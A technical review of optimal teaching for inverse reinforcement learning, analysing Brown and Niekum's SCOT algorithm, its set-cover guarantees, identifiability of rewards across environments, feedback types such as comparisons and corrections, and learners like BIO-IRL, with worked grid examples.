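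### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, SCOT, counts constraints and never measures volume. It takes the following steps.

1. Compute the optimal policy π* from the true weights w*. The teacher has to solve the robot's decision problem only this once.
2. Compute the feature counts of every action in every state. They satisfy μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)], where μ(s′) is the count from the next state onward under π*. This is a system of linear equations, so it is much cheaper to solve than the decision problem.
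3. Write down the inequality for every state, optimal action and alternative, and scale each difference vector to length 1.
4. Remove the duplicates and the redundant inequalities by linear programming. Call the remaining list U.
5. Generate the candidate demonstrations by following π* for a set number of steps from each possible start. One run per start is enough if the policy is deterministic; otherwise make several. List the inequalities that each candidate implies.
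6. Choose the candidate that shows the most constraints in U that are still missing, cross those off, and repeat until none is missing.

On the six-cell grid, U contains the constraints w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. Candidate demonstrations from all five starts show the first constraint, but only the one from the top right also shows the second. SCOT therefore chooses that demonstration and stops.

The last step is an instance of set cover, the standard computer science problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element of a given list. Here the elements are the binding constraints, and each set contains the constraints that one candidate demonstration shows.

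*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) supports giving a demonstration credit for a constraint only if it shows exactly that inequality. It proves, for a closely related learner, that other inequalities cannot together imply a missing binding constraint. This learner practices behavior cloning, meaning it copies the teacher's choice of action without inferring a reward. It scores each action by a weighted sum of features and keeps every weight vector that strictly prefers the demonstrated actions. A set of demonstrations teaches it the whole policy if and only if the set shows every binding constraint, up to a positive multiple, because a binding constraint is an edge of the cone formed by all the difference vectors, and no combination of the other vectors can produce an edge.

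In one example, a board has six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, and the rightmost one if several tie. The learner's two features are the slot number and the number of edges, so the rule reduces to two constraints: a higher slot number must count in a diamond's favor, and one extra edge must outweigh five slots. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach it. In one, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. In the other, two diamonds tie for the most edges, and the correct choice is the one farther right.

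Bharti and colleagues exclude ties. With ties, SCOT's exact matching can be too strict. Suppose the robot demonstrates two equally good actions, so that d · w = 0. Then c · w ≥ 0 and (c + d) · w ≥ 0 are equivalent, although c and c + d are different vectors. The redundancy check keeps only one of the two constraints, and SCOT doesn't count a demonstration of the other as covering it. SCOT may therefore add a demonstration that the learner doesn't need. It doesn't stop too early, as UVM does, because every constraint left in U still has to appear.

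Brown and Niekum also state that SCOT always terminates, because it must stop once it has demonstrated every optimal action in every state. This assumes that the candidates reach every state. If the robot on the six-cell grid could start only in the bottom right, no candidate would pass through the top right cell, so 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ would stay on the list and the loop, as written, would never end. Building U from the candidates alone avoids this problem. Brown and Niekum do this when there are infinitely many states and they have to work with a sample of routes.

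### When the greedy choice takes too many

SCOT's last step is greedy, so it can miss the smallest set. Suppose a policy has six binding constraints and the teacher has three candidate demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Constraints it shows |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 5, 6 |

SCOT begins with C, which shows four constraints. Constraints 1 and 4 are still missing, and no single demonstration shows both, so it adds A and then B. It chooses three demonstrations, although A and B alone would have been enough.

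This cannot happen with two features. A cone in the plane has at most two binding constraints, so either one demonstration shows both or the teacher needs two. With three features a cone can have any number of sides, which lets Bharti and colleagues turn any set cover problem into a teaching problem. They represent each element by a vector whose first two entries lie on a circle and whose third entry is 10. If the vectors are spread around the circle, each one is an edge of the cone, and the teacher can group them into demonstrations in any way. Finding the smallest teaching set for their learner is therefore NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

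The construction also works for IRL if each task consists of a single decision. Each action leads to its own final state, which has the features that Bharti and colleagues give the action. The inequalities are then the same up to the discount factor, so the three demonstrations above can come from a real IRL problem. Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that matches a policy's BEC is therefore NP-hard too.

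The gap between the greedy set and the smallest set can also grow. The six constraints can be arranged in two rows, with 1 to 3 above 4 to 6, so that A and B each show one row and C shows the last two columns. If each row instead has seven constraints, C can be replaced by two demonstrations, one showing four columns and the other showing two of the remaining three. The greedy algorithm first picks the four columns (eight constraints) over a row (seven), then the two columns (four constraints) over the rest of a row (three). It then needs both rows to cover the last column, so it picks four demonstrations when A and B alone would be enough. The gap keeps growing with longer rows built the same way.

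| Binding constraints | Smallest set | Greedy set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 62 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

### The approximation guarantee

Brown and Niekum state in Theorem 2 that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the teaching problem, and in a supporting proposition they apply this factor to "the minimum number of demonstrations". Multiplying the minimum by this factor gives about 63% of it, which no method can achieve. A more charitable reading is that SCOT uses at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum. The example with six constraints is compatible with this bound, but the one with 14 violates it because SCOT uses twice the minimum.

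The proof is a single sentence that cites the 1978 theorem and a 1982 paper by Wolsey, which address different problems. The 1978 theorem bounds how much a fixed number of demonstrations can cover, which is how Cakmak and Lopes use it, whereas SCOT requires 100% coverage and tries to minimize the number of demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction for machine teaching in general, between minimizing the effort needed for the learner to do well enough and maximizing learning for a fixed amount of effort.

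A short proof in UC Riverside's *Set Cover (unweighted version)* shows how the two bounds are related. Let n be the number of binding constraints and k* the size of the smallest set that shows them all. At any stage, the k* demonstrations in that set together show everything that is still missing. At least one of them must therefore show 1/k* of it, and the greedy choice shows at least as much. After k choices, the number of constraints still missing is at most

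n(1 − 1/k*)^k ≤ n · e^(−k/k*).

If k = k*, this is n/e, so the greedy set has covered at least 1 − 1/e of the constraints, which gives the 63% figure. To cover all of them, the number missing has to fall below one, and the formula guarantees this only after about k* · ln n choices. With 20 constraints and a smallest set of five demonstrations, the left side of the formula guarantees that at most six constraints are missing after five choices and none after 14.

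*Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, a page of lecture-style notes from algnotes, gives a slightly sharper bound. The greedy set is at most H(d) times as large as the smallest, where d is the largest number of constraints that any one demonstration shows and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, or roughly 0.58 + ln d. In the example with six constraints, d is 4 and H(4) is 2.08. The smallest set has two demonstrations, so SCOT could use at most four, and it used three.

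Wolsey's paper supports the logarithmic bound on the number of demonstrations, which is weaker than the constant one Brown and Niekum claim. As algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* explains, he extended the greedy analysis from set cover to any submodular quantity, and his simplest guarantee requires the quantity to take whole-number values. SCOT has a better guarantee than UVM because it counts the constraints shown, which gives a whole number, while UVM measures the volume removed, which does not.

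The greedy algorithm's factor of ln n is close to the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee. Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably smaller factor unless a wide class of problems thought to be hard turns out to be nearly easy.

The bound is much tighter when the teacher shows single steps instead of whole routes. A single step compares one action with its alternatives, so it can show at most |A| − 1 constraints, where |A| is the number of actions. SCOT therefore uses at most H(|A| − 1) times the smallest number of steps, however many constraints there are, where H denotes the harmonic number. On a grid with four moves, this factor is H(3), or about 1.83. Bharti and colleagues give the ratio for their learner as log(|A| − 1), which cannot be exact for small |A| because it is zero with two actions.

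The greedy method may typically do better than these bounds. Bharti and colleagues ran it on 12 versions of an artificial problem whose smallest teaching set they knew, and it found that set every time. But the problem suits the method, because each state in the smallest set shows a constraint that no state outside the set shows, so any complete set would have to include all of these states.

Despite the error in the theorem, SCOT's demonstrations still show every binding constraint. Only the guarantee about their number changes. That change matters when Brown and Niekum use the size of SCOT's set as a lower bound on the number of questions a robot must ask, because a greedy set can be larger than the minimum. If SCOT returns 12 demonstrations and none shows more than four constraints, the minimum is at least 12/2.08, which rounds up to six. Larian and colleagues use the same greedy cover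 to teach across several environments, where the logarithmic bound applies again at each stage.

### What the learner has to do

SCOT's guarantee also depends on the learner. Brown and Niekum assume that the demonstrations contain no errors and that the learner treats them accordingly. On seeing action a in state s, the learner must discard every weight vector under which some other action would have been better. They call this the half-space assumption, and they prove it for three kinds of IRL:

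- Bayesian IRL, which starts with a probability for each reward function and updates it after each demonstration.
- Maximum likelihood IRL, which picks the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.
- Policy Matching, which looks for a reward whose policy resembles the demonstrated one.

The proof for Bayesian IRL starts from the probability that this learner assigns to an observed action,

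P(a | s, w) = e^(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ*(s, b)),

where Q* is the value of an action followed by the best plan under w, and α says how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. As α grows without limit, the probability of an inferior action falls to zero, so a single observation eliminates all weights that make the observed action inferior. Maximum likelihood IRL uses the same formula. For Policy Matching, Brown and Niekum rely on an earlier proof that it has the same solutions as Bayesian IRL.

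With a finite α, the learner never rules out any weights completely. For example, when α = 1, the formula gives the robot's move down from the top right of the six-cell grid a probability of 42% under the true weights (−1, −4) and 23% under the mistaken weights (−1, −2). The move favors the true weights by less than two to one, though the rest of the route may add evidence. When α = 10, the probabilities are 99% and 0.8%. SCOT treats a constraint as covered after showing it once, but a learner who allows for mistakes may need to see it several times.

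Brown and Niekum's definitions also leave a gap for single-step demonstrations, which they do not discuss. The constraints in U are based on the robot's own policy after the first step, whereas the learner's Q* is based on the best plan under whatever weights the learner is considering. A learner who sees only one step can therefore imagine a different continuation from the robot's. The difference does no harm when the demonstration is a whole route on a map without chance outcomes, because the learner sees what the robot does next.

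On the six-cell grid, the single step down from the top right shows both binding constraints, so SCOT would teach only that step. But the step does not rule out the weights (1, −4), which violate w₀ ≤ 0 by making white cells rewarding. A robot with these weights would stay on white forever, and moving down keeps it on white just as pushing against the wall does. After seeing the step, a Bayesian learner with very large α that began with equal belief in every direction on the circle would place about two thirds of its belief on weights that reward staying on white. A maximum likelihood learner would avoid these weights, because they make the step one of three equally good moves and so give it a probability of one third, while the true weights give it a probability of one. Brown and Niekum used a maximum likelihood learner when they tested SCOT with single steps, and it recovered nearly optimal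 behavior. Showing the whole route removes the problem for both learners, because a robot rewarded for staying on white would never walk to the end.

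## Proofs about what one environment leaves undetermined

SCOT stops once its demonstrations show every binding constraint of the robot's policy on one map. On another map, the same robot may face a choice that those constraints do not determine. Suppose the true weights on the six-cell grid are (−1, −4). The demonstration from the top right teaches the policy's whole BEC, w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁, and a learner who picks (−1, −3) makes no mistakes there. Now add a third row of white cells and replace the center cell with a wall. The way around from the top right takes six moves instead of four, while the shortcut through the grey cell still takes two. Under the true weights, going around is worth −5.22 and the shortcut −5.41, so the robot goes around. The learner values the shortcut at −4.51, so it takes the shortcut and loses 0.19 under the true weights.

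On the larger map, a demonstration from the top right gives 3.786w₀ ≥ w₁, which rules out (−1, −3). The larger map's BEC lies inside the smaller map's, so only teaching on the larger map is enough for both. The constraints also depend on the robot's true weights. If they were (−1, −3), the robot on the larger map would cross the grey cell when starting from the top right, but go around it when starting one cell lower. Those two routes would put the ratio of grey to white between 2.54 and 3.79, giving the ratio its first upper limit.

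Larian and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with two grids that have the same weights but place the white, grey and end cells differently. All the optimal demonstrations on the first grid narrow the weights to a region strictly inside the one left by those on the second. The researchers then sampled 200 random layouts of two rows and three columns. Some narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

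An earlier example, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a cell y and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one new maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which gives information about the relative size of the two rewards. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "experimental" because observing the agent in new environments (MDPs without their rewards) can remove it. They call ambiguity that would remain even after observing the agent in every environment "representational".

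### The span of feature differences

Larian and colleagues prove a theorem about when a second environment adds information that the first cannot provide. Let M₁ and M₂ be two environments with the same features and the same true weights. Let V₁ be the span of the differences in feature counts between all pairs of possible routes in M₁, meaning every vector that can be built by scaling and adding those differences, and define V₂ the same way for M₂. If V₂ contains a direction outside V₁, some weight vector fits all the feedback that anyone could give in M₁ but conflicts with feedback from M₂.

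The proof uses a direction u that is orthogonal to V₁ but not to V₂. Adding a multiple of u to w* does not change the difference in value between any two routes in M₁, so feedback in M₁ cannot distinguish the new weights from w*. In M₂, at least one pair of routes differs along u, and adding a large enough multiple reverses the preference between them.

The delivery map without a recharging station is an example. Every route there has a recharge count of zero, so u can be (0, −1, 0). Suppose a second map has a station that takes two extra actions to visit. Under w*, the stop adds 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 to the total reward. Adding 2u to w* gives (−3, 1.5, −1), which produces the same reward as w* for every route on the first map, but under these weights the stop changes the reward by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A learner with these weights would skip the station and lose 1.5 in reward under w*.

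Amin, Jiang and Singh made the central observation earlier, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They noted that if every available policy gives the same total along some direction, a learner may never recover the reward along that direction, even if the learner can add any known reward to the task. When the totals vary in every direction, their bound on the learner's error is inversely proportional to the variation in the direction where the totals vary least.

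The theorem covers fewer cases than the two grids suggest. In grids with two features, route differences usually span the whole plane, and the theorem then gives no result. On the six-cell grid, pushing against the wall before going around changes only the white count, while the shortcut changes both counts, so V₁ is already the whole plane. From the top right, the robot can also spend any number of steps on white and grey, in any order. Some pairs of routes therefore trade slightly more than four units of white for one of grey, and others slightly less, with ratios as close to four as one wants. Anyone who knew the robot's preference in all these pairs would know that grey is exactly four times as bad as white. This is a deduction from the definitions. The regions that Larian and colleagues draw for their two grids differ because they use only optimal demonstrations, which never compare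 two inferior routes.

### Equivalence across all tasks

Even a learner who could watch the robot in every possible environment might not be able to determine its reward completely. Suppose the hidden reward θ gives each state its own number, and in each task the demonstrator maximizes the sum of θ and a known task reward R. Amin and colleagues call θ and θ′ behaviorally equivalent if the two have the same set of optimal policies for every environment and every R. They prove that this happens exactly when θ − θ′ is the same constant in every state.

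The first half of the proof shows that adding a constant reward at every step changes every policy's total by the same amount, because the tasks never end. The second half assumes that θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant and sets R = −θ′. Every state then has zero reward under θ′ + R, so all policies are equally good. Under θ + R, some state has a higher reward than another, so some policies are better than others in an environment that offers a choice between those two states.

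The known reward also fixes the scale, because the learner can measure the hidden reward in the known reward's units. Amin and colleagues set the hidden reward of one reference state to zero and let the demonstrator either stay in a state s or move to the reference state. If it stays, the hidden reward θ(s) plus the known reward R(s) is at least zero. Each new task changes R(s) and halves the range of possible values of θ(s), for all states at once. If the values start between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine each one to within 0.001. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that without an added reward, both the positive scale and the additive constant remain undetermined.

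This result and the theorem on spans apply to different settings. Larian and colleagues assume a fixed list of features and two given environments, whereas Amin and colleagues allow any reward on the states and any environment. Their equivalence is also stricter than membership of a BEC. It requires the whole set of optimal policies to match, which excludes the boundary cases in which a learner breaks ties badly.

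For a reward built from features, the constant matters only if the features can express one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves this for agents that randomize but favor better actions. The delivery robot's action feature is 1 at every step, so its weights can express a constant. But its task ends on delivery, so adding a constant can change which behavior is best. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes the action weight from −1 to +1, and the robot would then collect more reward by never arriving. Across all layouts, then, only the positive scale of its weights should remain unknown. Narrowing the weights that far would require large layouts. For example, if the robot takes 29 extra actions to avoid ten patches of mud on one map, but crosses ten patches on another where avoiding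 them takes 31, the penalty for each patch is between 2.9 and 3.1 actions.

For randomizing agents, far fewer environments can be enough. One agent's policy leaves one free number per state, so two environments give 2|S| unknowns and |S| × |A| equations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* concludes that two environments typically suffice if actions have varied enough effects. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is known up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which a computer can check. They also prove that this condition always fails when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, since a bonus for every rainy day would never change what the robot does.

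Satisfying the rank condition does not protect a learner from small errors in the demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two environments in which actions have no effect, except that one action in one state of the second environment shifts the next state's probability by β. The rank condition holds for every positive β, however small, but if the demonstrators are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can perform very poorly in a new environment.

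A learner can do well without ever identifying the reward. Amin and colleagues consider a robot that proposes a policy for each new task and sees a demonstration only when it makes a mistake, meaning that its loss exceeds ε. They prove that with d features the robot makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. With three features and ε = 0.1 (on a scale where weights and average feature totals are at most 1 in size), the robot makes at most 101 mistakes, however many tasks it faces.

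### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

A demonstration is one of several ways to give information about a reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of them as a choice from a set of options, where every option corresponds to some robot behavior. If the person chooses perfectly, the chosen behavior is worth at least as much as every other option. Larian and colleagues use this to define the generalized BEC. For a collection of feedback D from one or more environments, it is the set of all w such that

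w · (μ(ξ⁺) − μ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

for every pair in D in which the person preferred route ξ⁺ to route ξ⁻. The table gives an example of each kind of feedback on the six-cell grid with true weights (−1, −4).

| Feedback | Preferred route from the top right | Alternative | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | around | every other route from there | w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ |
| Comparison | push against the wall twice, then around | through the grey cell | 3.786w₀ ≥ w₁ |
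| Correction | around | the robot's own route through the grey cell | 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ |
| Emergency stop | stay put forever | enter the grey cell and remain there | w₀ ≥ w₁ |

The emergency stop requires an extra assumption, that a halted robot keeps collecting the reward of the cell where it stands. The correction is simplified, because it compares the new route only with the robot's original. Jeon and colleagues call that an "improvement", and they compare a physical correction with every other push the person might have given.

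In three propositions, Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region, with strictly less volume, than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. They argue that each of the other kinds of feedback is a restricted comparison. In a demonstration the winner must be an optimal route, in a correction both routes must have the same start, and in an emergency stop both must share their opening steps. Unrestricted comparisons yield every constraint that the others yield, and usually more. On the six-cell grid, comparisons give the exact ratio of the grey weight to the white weight, which no demonstration can.

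The strict inequalities depend on an assumption in the appendix that the propositions don't state. It requires that some comparison cut a piece of positive volume off the region that the other kind of feedback leaves. This is very nearly the conclusion, so the strictness is assumed more than proved. The assumption can also fail. If a robot only chooses between two routes from one start, a demonstration and a comparison give the same single constraint. Corrections on the six-cell grid are a less artificial example. The pairs of routes that fix the ratio at four can all start in the top right cell, so unlimited corrections give the same answer as unlimited comparisons, and both regions have zero volume.

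Even the weaker claim, that the comparison region lies inside the others, needs repairs:

- Tied routes break it for demonstrations. Suppose a robot has only two routes and they are equally good. Demonstrating both forces their values to be equal, which leaves a flat region, but the comparison region uses only strict preferences and so excludes nothing.
- The formulas for corrections and emergency stops omit the condition that the person really prefers the first route under w*. As printed, they require every correction to be an improvement and every halt to be welcome. On the six-cell grid, the second requirement would make stopping in the top right at least as good as going around, which the true weights contradict.
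- With chance outcomes, an optimal policy can produce an unlucky route that is worse than some other possible route. The demonstration formula therefore assumes that each action has one possible result, as in the experiments of Larian and colleagues.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines ambiguity in a way that avoids the trouble with ties. One source of data is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. A complete ranking of routes, ties included, determines which routes are best from each start, so when outcomes don't depend on chance, complete comparisons are never more ambiguous than demonstrations.

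### Why demonstrations win with few queries

With five randomly drawn pieces of feedback of each kind, the order between demonstrations and comparisons reverses. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. One demonstration gives many inequalities. The route around the six-cell grid gives 12, because it has four moves with three alternatives each. A comparison gives only one, and if one of the two routes is far better than the other, the boundary lies far from w* and excludes little of the remaining region.

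Comparisons have an advantage only once further demonstrations add no information. Larian and colleagues measured the remaining volume for budgets of 1 to 20, with 100 random draws for each. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every budget, and comparisons came close only from a budget of about 15. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations, but its curves stop before that happens.

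A teacher who knows w* need not draw comparisons at random. On the six-cell grid, the two comparisons that put the ratio of grey to white between 3.79 and 4.32 leave 0.5% of the circle of possible weights, while the complete policy leaves 6.0%. The result for small budgets therefore reflects the random choice of feedback more than what each kind of feedback can do. Jeon and colleagues studied a robot that picks the kind of feedback it expects to learn most from. In their test environments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were the best choice later, for fine-tuning.

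### Choosing environments before feedback

In Lee's delivery domain, the demonstrations span thousands of layouts, so the teacher can already choose among environments. Larian and colleagues make that choice explicit in Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), which extends SCOT to several environments and all four kinds of feedback. The teacher knows w* and a set of training environments, and proceeds as follows.

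1. List the constraints that every available piece of feedback in every training environment would give, and remove duplicates. Call the list U.
2. Choose the environment that can supply the most constraints in U that are still missing, cross them off, and repeat until the chosen environments can supply all of U.
3. Restore the full list. Within the chosen environments, pick the piece of feedback that shows the most missing constraints, and repeat until none is missing.

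The teaching cost minimizes the number of environments first and uses the number of pieces of feedback only to break ties. This makes sense if setting up a new environment is expensive, but it can waste feedback. Suppose one map can supply six constraints, one per demonstration, while two other maps can each supply a different three of them in a single demonstration. HSCOT chooses the first map and shows six demonstrations, although two would have been enough.

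The published version of HSCOT also leaves redundant constraints in U, removing only duplicates. On the six-cell grid, SCOT needs only the top-right demonstration, but HSCOT would still look for the redundant constraint 0.1w₀ ≥ w₁ and add a demonstration that starts in the grey cell. Removing redundant constraints from U, as SCOT does, would prevent this.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner picks environments greedily without knowing the reward. It chooses the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in volume, whatever the agent does. HSCOT's teacher can compute in advance what the robot will do everywhere, so it doesn't have to plan for the worst case. Neither method can cover constraints that arise only in environments outside its list. Larian and colleagues therefore assume that the training environments and those the robot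 meets later come from the same distribution.

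## Simulations with algorithms as the learners

Proofs establish when a set of demonstrations contains enough information, but not how well a learning algorithm uses that information. Researchers have tested this by generating random maps, teaching an algorithm with demonstrations, and scoring its resulting behavior under the true weights.

### Counting constraints against measuring volume

Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with UVM, the older method that picks demonstrations by the volume they remove. They used 20 random nine-by-nine grids, with one of eight features in each cell. Every demonstration was a single step. The learner was a Bayesian IRL algorithm that tried 10,000 candidate weight vectors and kept the one that made the demonstrations most probable. Brown and Niekum ran UVM until no further demonstration lowered its volume estimate, instead of setting a volume threshold.

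| Teaching method | Steps shown | Regret | Cells with a wrong move | Teacher's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVM, 10,000 sample points | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 s |
| UVM, 100,000 points | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| UVM, 1 million points | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| UVM, 10 million points | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
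| Randomly chosen steps | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |

UVM's sets are smaller because it stopped too early, either when its sample points had missed the remaining cone or when it had demonstrated two tied moves. A larger sample makes a miss less likely, which is why each tenfold increase added between one and two steps to the set, but a larger sample doesn't help with ties. With 10 million points, UVM took almost three hours, and the learner still chose a wrong move in about 15 of the 81 cells. With SCOT, which took about a second, the learner chose a wrong move in an average of about one cell for every two grids.

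Removing redundant constraints cut SCOT's set by three quarters without measurably increasing regret. Brown and Niekum attribute the small difference in wrong moves to chance in the learner's sampling.

For the last row of the table, Brown and Niekum drew 20 steps at random from the optimal policy. The average of 17.7 is about what remains if repeated draws count only once. These random steps took no computation and led to far less regret than UVM's best sets. SCOT's sets are almost the same size as the random ones, so the table doesn't support Brown and Niekum's conclusion that SCOT needs significantly fewer steps than random sampling. It does support the claim that SCOT's steps teach more, since the learner made about one fifteenth as many wrong moves and lost one fifteenth as much reward as it did with random steps. The experiment doesn't show how many random steps would match SCOT.

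A second test varied the number of features on a six-by-six grid and averaged the results over 30 runs. The robot's policy was deterministic, to avoid the problem with ties, and each demonstration lasted six steps. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew. The number chosen by UVM, with a million sample points, leveled off and even fell slightly, although more features mean more ratios to teach. Brown and Niekum found that UVM consistently chose too few demonstrations with about ten or more features, while using nearly a thousand times as much computation as SCOT. Ties cannot explain this result, so UVM's volume estimate is a separate weakness.

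### SCOT as a benchmark for learners that ask questions

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to see. A robot might pick a cell and ask a person to demonstrate the best route from there. SCOT needs the true weights, so it cannot choose the robot's questions, but its demonstrations can serve as a standard for judging them. Brown and Niekum tested four ways of choosing questions on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. Each answer was an optimal route of 20 steps, after which a Bayesian learner updated its best guess of the weights.

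- Random questions start from any cell.
- Max Entropy asks about the cell where the learner is least sure which action is best.
- Max Infogain asks for the route that it expects to change the learner's beliefs most.
- Max VaR (value at risk) asks about the cell where the learner's current choice could cost most, measured by the 95th percentile of the loss over the rewards it still considers possible.

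All four performed similarly at first. With more questions, Max Infogain and Max VaR did better, while Max Entropy ended up no better than random. Max VaR performed nearly as well as SCOT's sequence. One likely reason for Max Entropy's result is that it ignores how much two actions differ in value, though being unsure between them matters little when they are worth nearly the same.

Brown and Niekum describe SCOT's sequence as an approximation to a lower bound on the number of questions. It isn't a true lower bound, partly because a greedy set can be larger than the smallest one. SCOT also starts with the demonstration that shows the most constraints, even if violating them would lose little reward. A demonstration that shows a single constraint may reduce regret faster if violating that constraint would lose a lot of reward. A learner can also make a good guess before it has seen every constraint.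 Max VaR came close to SCOT, so it did about as well as a greedy teacher who knew the weights, but better sequences of questions may still exist.

### A learner that expects a helpful teacher

Most IRL algorithms treat each demonstration as a random sample of the demonstrator's behavior. A good teacher chooses demonstrations for what they reveal, so the choice itself carries information. Brown and Niekum built a learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), that uses this information. It multiplies the usual probability of the demonstrated actions by a second factor:

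P(D | w) ∝ e^(−λ · gap(D, w)) × Π P(a | s, w).

The gap measures how far the demonstrations D fall short of what a good teacher with weights w would have shown. To compute it, the learner assumes w is true, finds the optimal policy and runs SCOT on it, keeping the first m demonstrations SCOT chooses, where m is the number in D. It then scores both sets by how closely the directions of their constraints match those of the policy's BEC, and the gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. The parameter λ expresses how confident the learner is that its teacher chose well. With λ = 0, BIO-IRL is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

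Brown and Niekum illustrate the idea with a short row of states, each orange, white or black, and two actions in each state. The learner sees one demonstration, which is consistent with several policies. Ordinary Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to every reward that leads to any of these policies. BIO-IRL favors the rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. The teacher did not start at the far left and walk all the way to the right, as an informative teacher would have done if black were always the best.

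The same reasoning can mislead a learner whose teacher wasn't trying to be informative. In the six-cell grid, the demonstration from the bottom right fits both (−1, −4) and (−1, −2). Under (−1, −4), a good teacher would have started at the top right, where one route shows every binding constraint and scores 1. The bottom-right route scores 0.935. Under (−1, −2), the robot takes the shortcut through the grey cell, no single route shows both binding constraints, and the bottom-right route is at least as good a first demonstration as any other. Under BIO-IRL with λ = 100, the value Brown and Niekum used in their larger test, (−1, −2) is at least about five times as likely as (−1, −4). (This calculation follows their formulas, with redundant constraints removed.) If the true weights were (−1, −4) and someone had picked the starting cell at random, the learner would have drawn the wrong conclusion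 from an accurate demonstration.

Oddly, BIO-IRL also lowers the likelihood when the learner receives a demonstration that scores higher than SCOT's choice, because the gap uses an absolute difference. For example, if SCOT opens with the top-right route under (−1, −2), the demonstration the learner received scores 0.940 and SCOT's choice scores 0.891. BIO-IRL lowers the likelihood as it would if the demonstration had scored lower than SCOT's choice by the same amount.

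The larger test was a ball-sorting task, in which a ball starts somewhere on a table and must go into one of four bins at the corners. The reward had five features, one for each bin and one for the table. Brown and Niekum drew 50 random rewards, used SCOT to choose the demonstrations and gave them one at a time to both learners. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL, as measured by both the share of wrong actions and the reward lost. The main text gives 25 starting positions for the ball, but a figure caption and the appendix give 36, from a six-by-six grid.

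In this test, SCOT was both the real teacher and the learner's model of its teacher, so BIO-IRL's assumption was correct by design. The result therefore estimates the benefit under the most favorable conditions. A learner would need to know whether its teacher is informative before setting λ, and Brown and Niekum leave how to estimate this to future work.

### Learners that update gradually

A SCOT demonstration has its full effect only if the learner discards every weight vector that contradicts it. Many learning algorithms instead adjust one current estimate a little at a time. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study such a learner. It randomizes its actions but favors the better ones, and for a linear reward it updates its weights after each demonstration by

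new w = w + η (μ(demonstration) − μ(learner's own policy from the same start)),

where η is a small step size. If the demonstration contains less of some feature than the learner would have collected, the weight of that feature falls.

On the six-cell grid, suppose the learner believes the weights are (−1, −2) and, to keep the arithmetic simple, always takes its best route. From the top right it goes through the grey cell, with counts of 1.81 for white and 0.9 for grey. The demonstration goes around the grey cell, with counts of 4.095 and 0. With η = 0.01, each showing raises the white weight by about 0.023 and lowers the grey weight by 0.009. After eight showings the weights are (−0.817, −2.072), and the learner still takes the shortcut. It changes its route after the ninth showing, but SCOT would have stopped after the first.

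Kamalaruban and colleagues designed two teachers that choose each demonstration based on the learner's progress. The "omniscient" teacher has access to the learner's current weights and update rule, and picks the demonstration that will move the weights closest to a target. They prove that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted regret. The proof assumes that some available demonstration always pushes the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner's form of reward can express the desired behavior. The "blackbox" teacher lacks access to the update rule. It estimates the learner's policy from tests, then demonstrates from the starting state where the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's.

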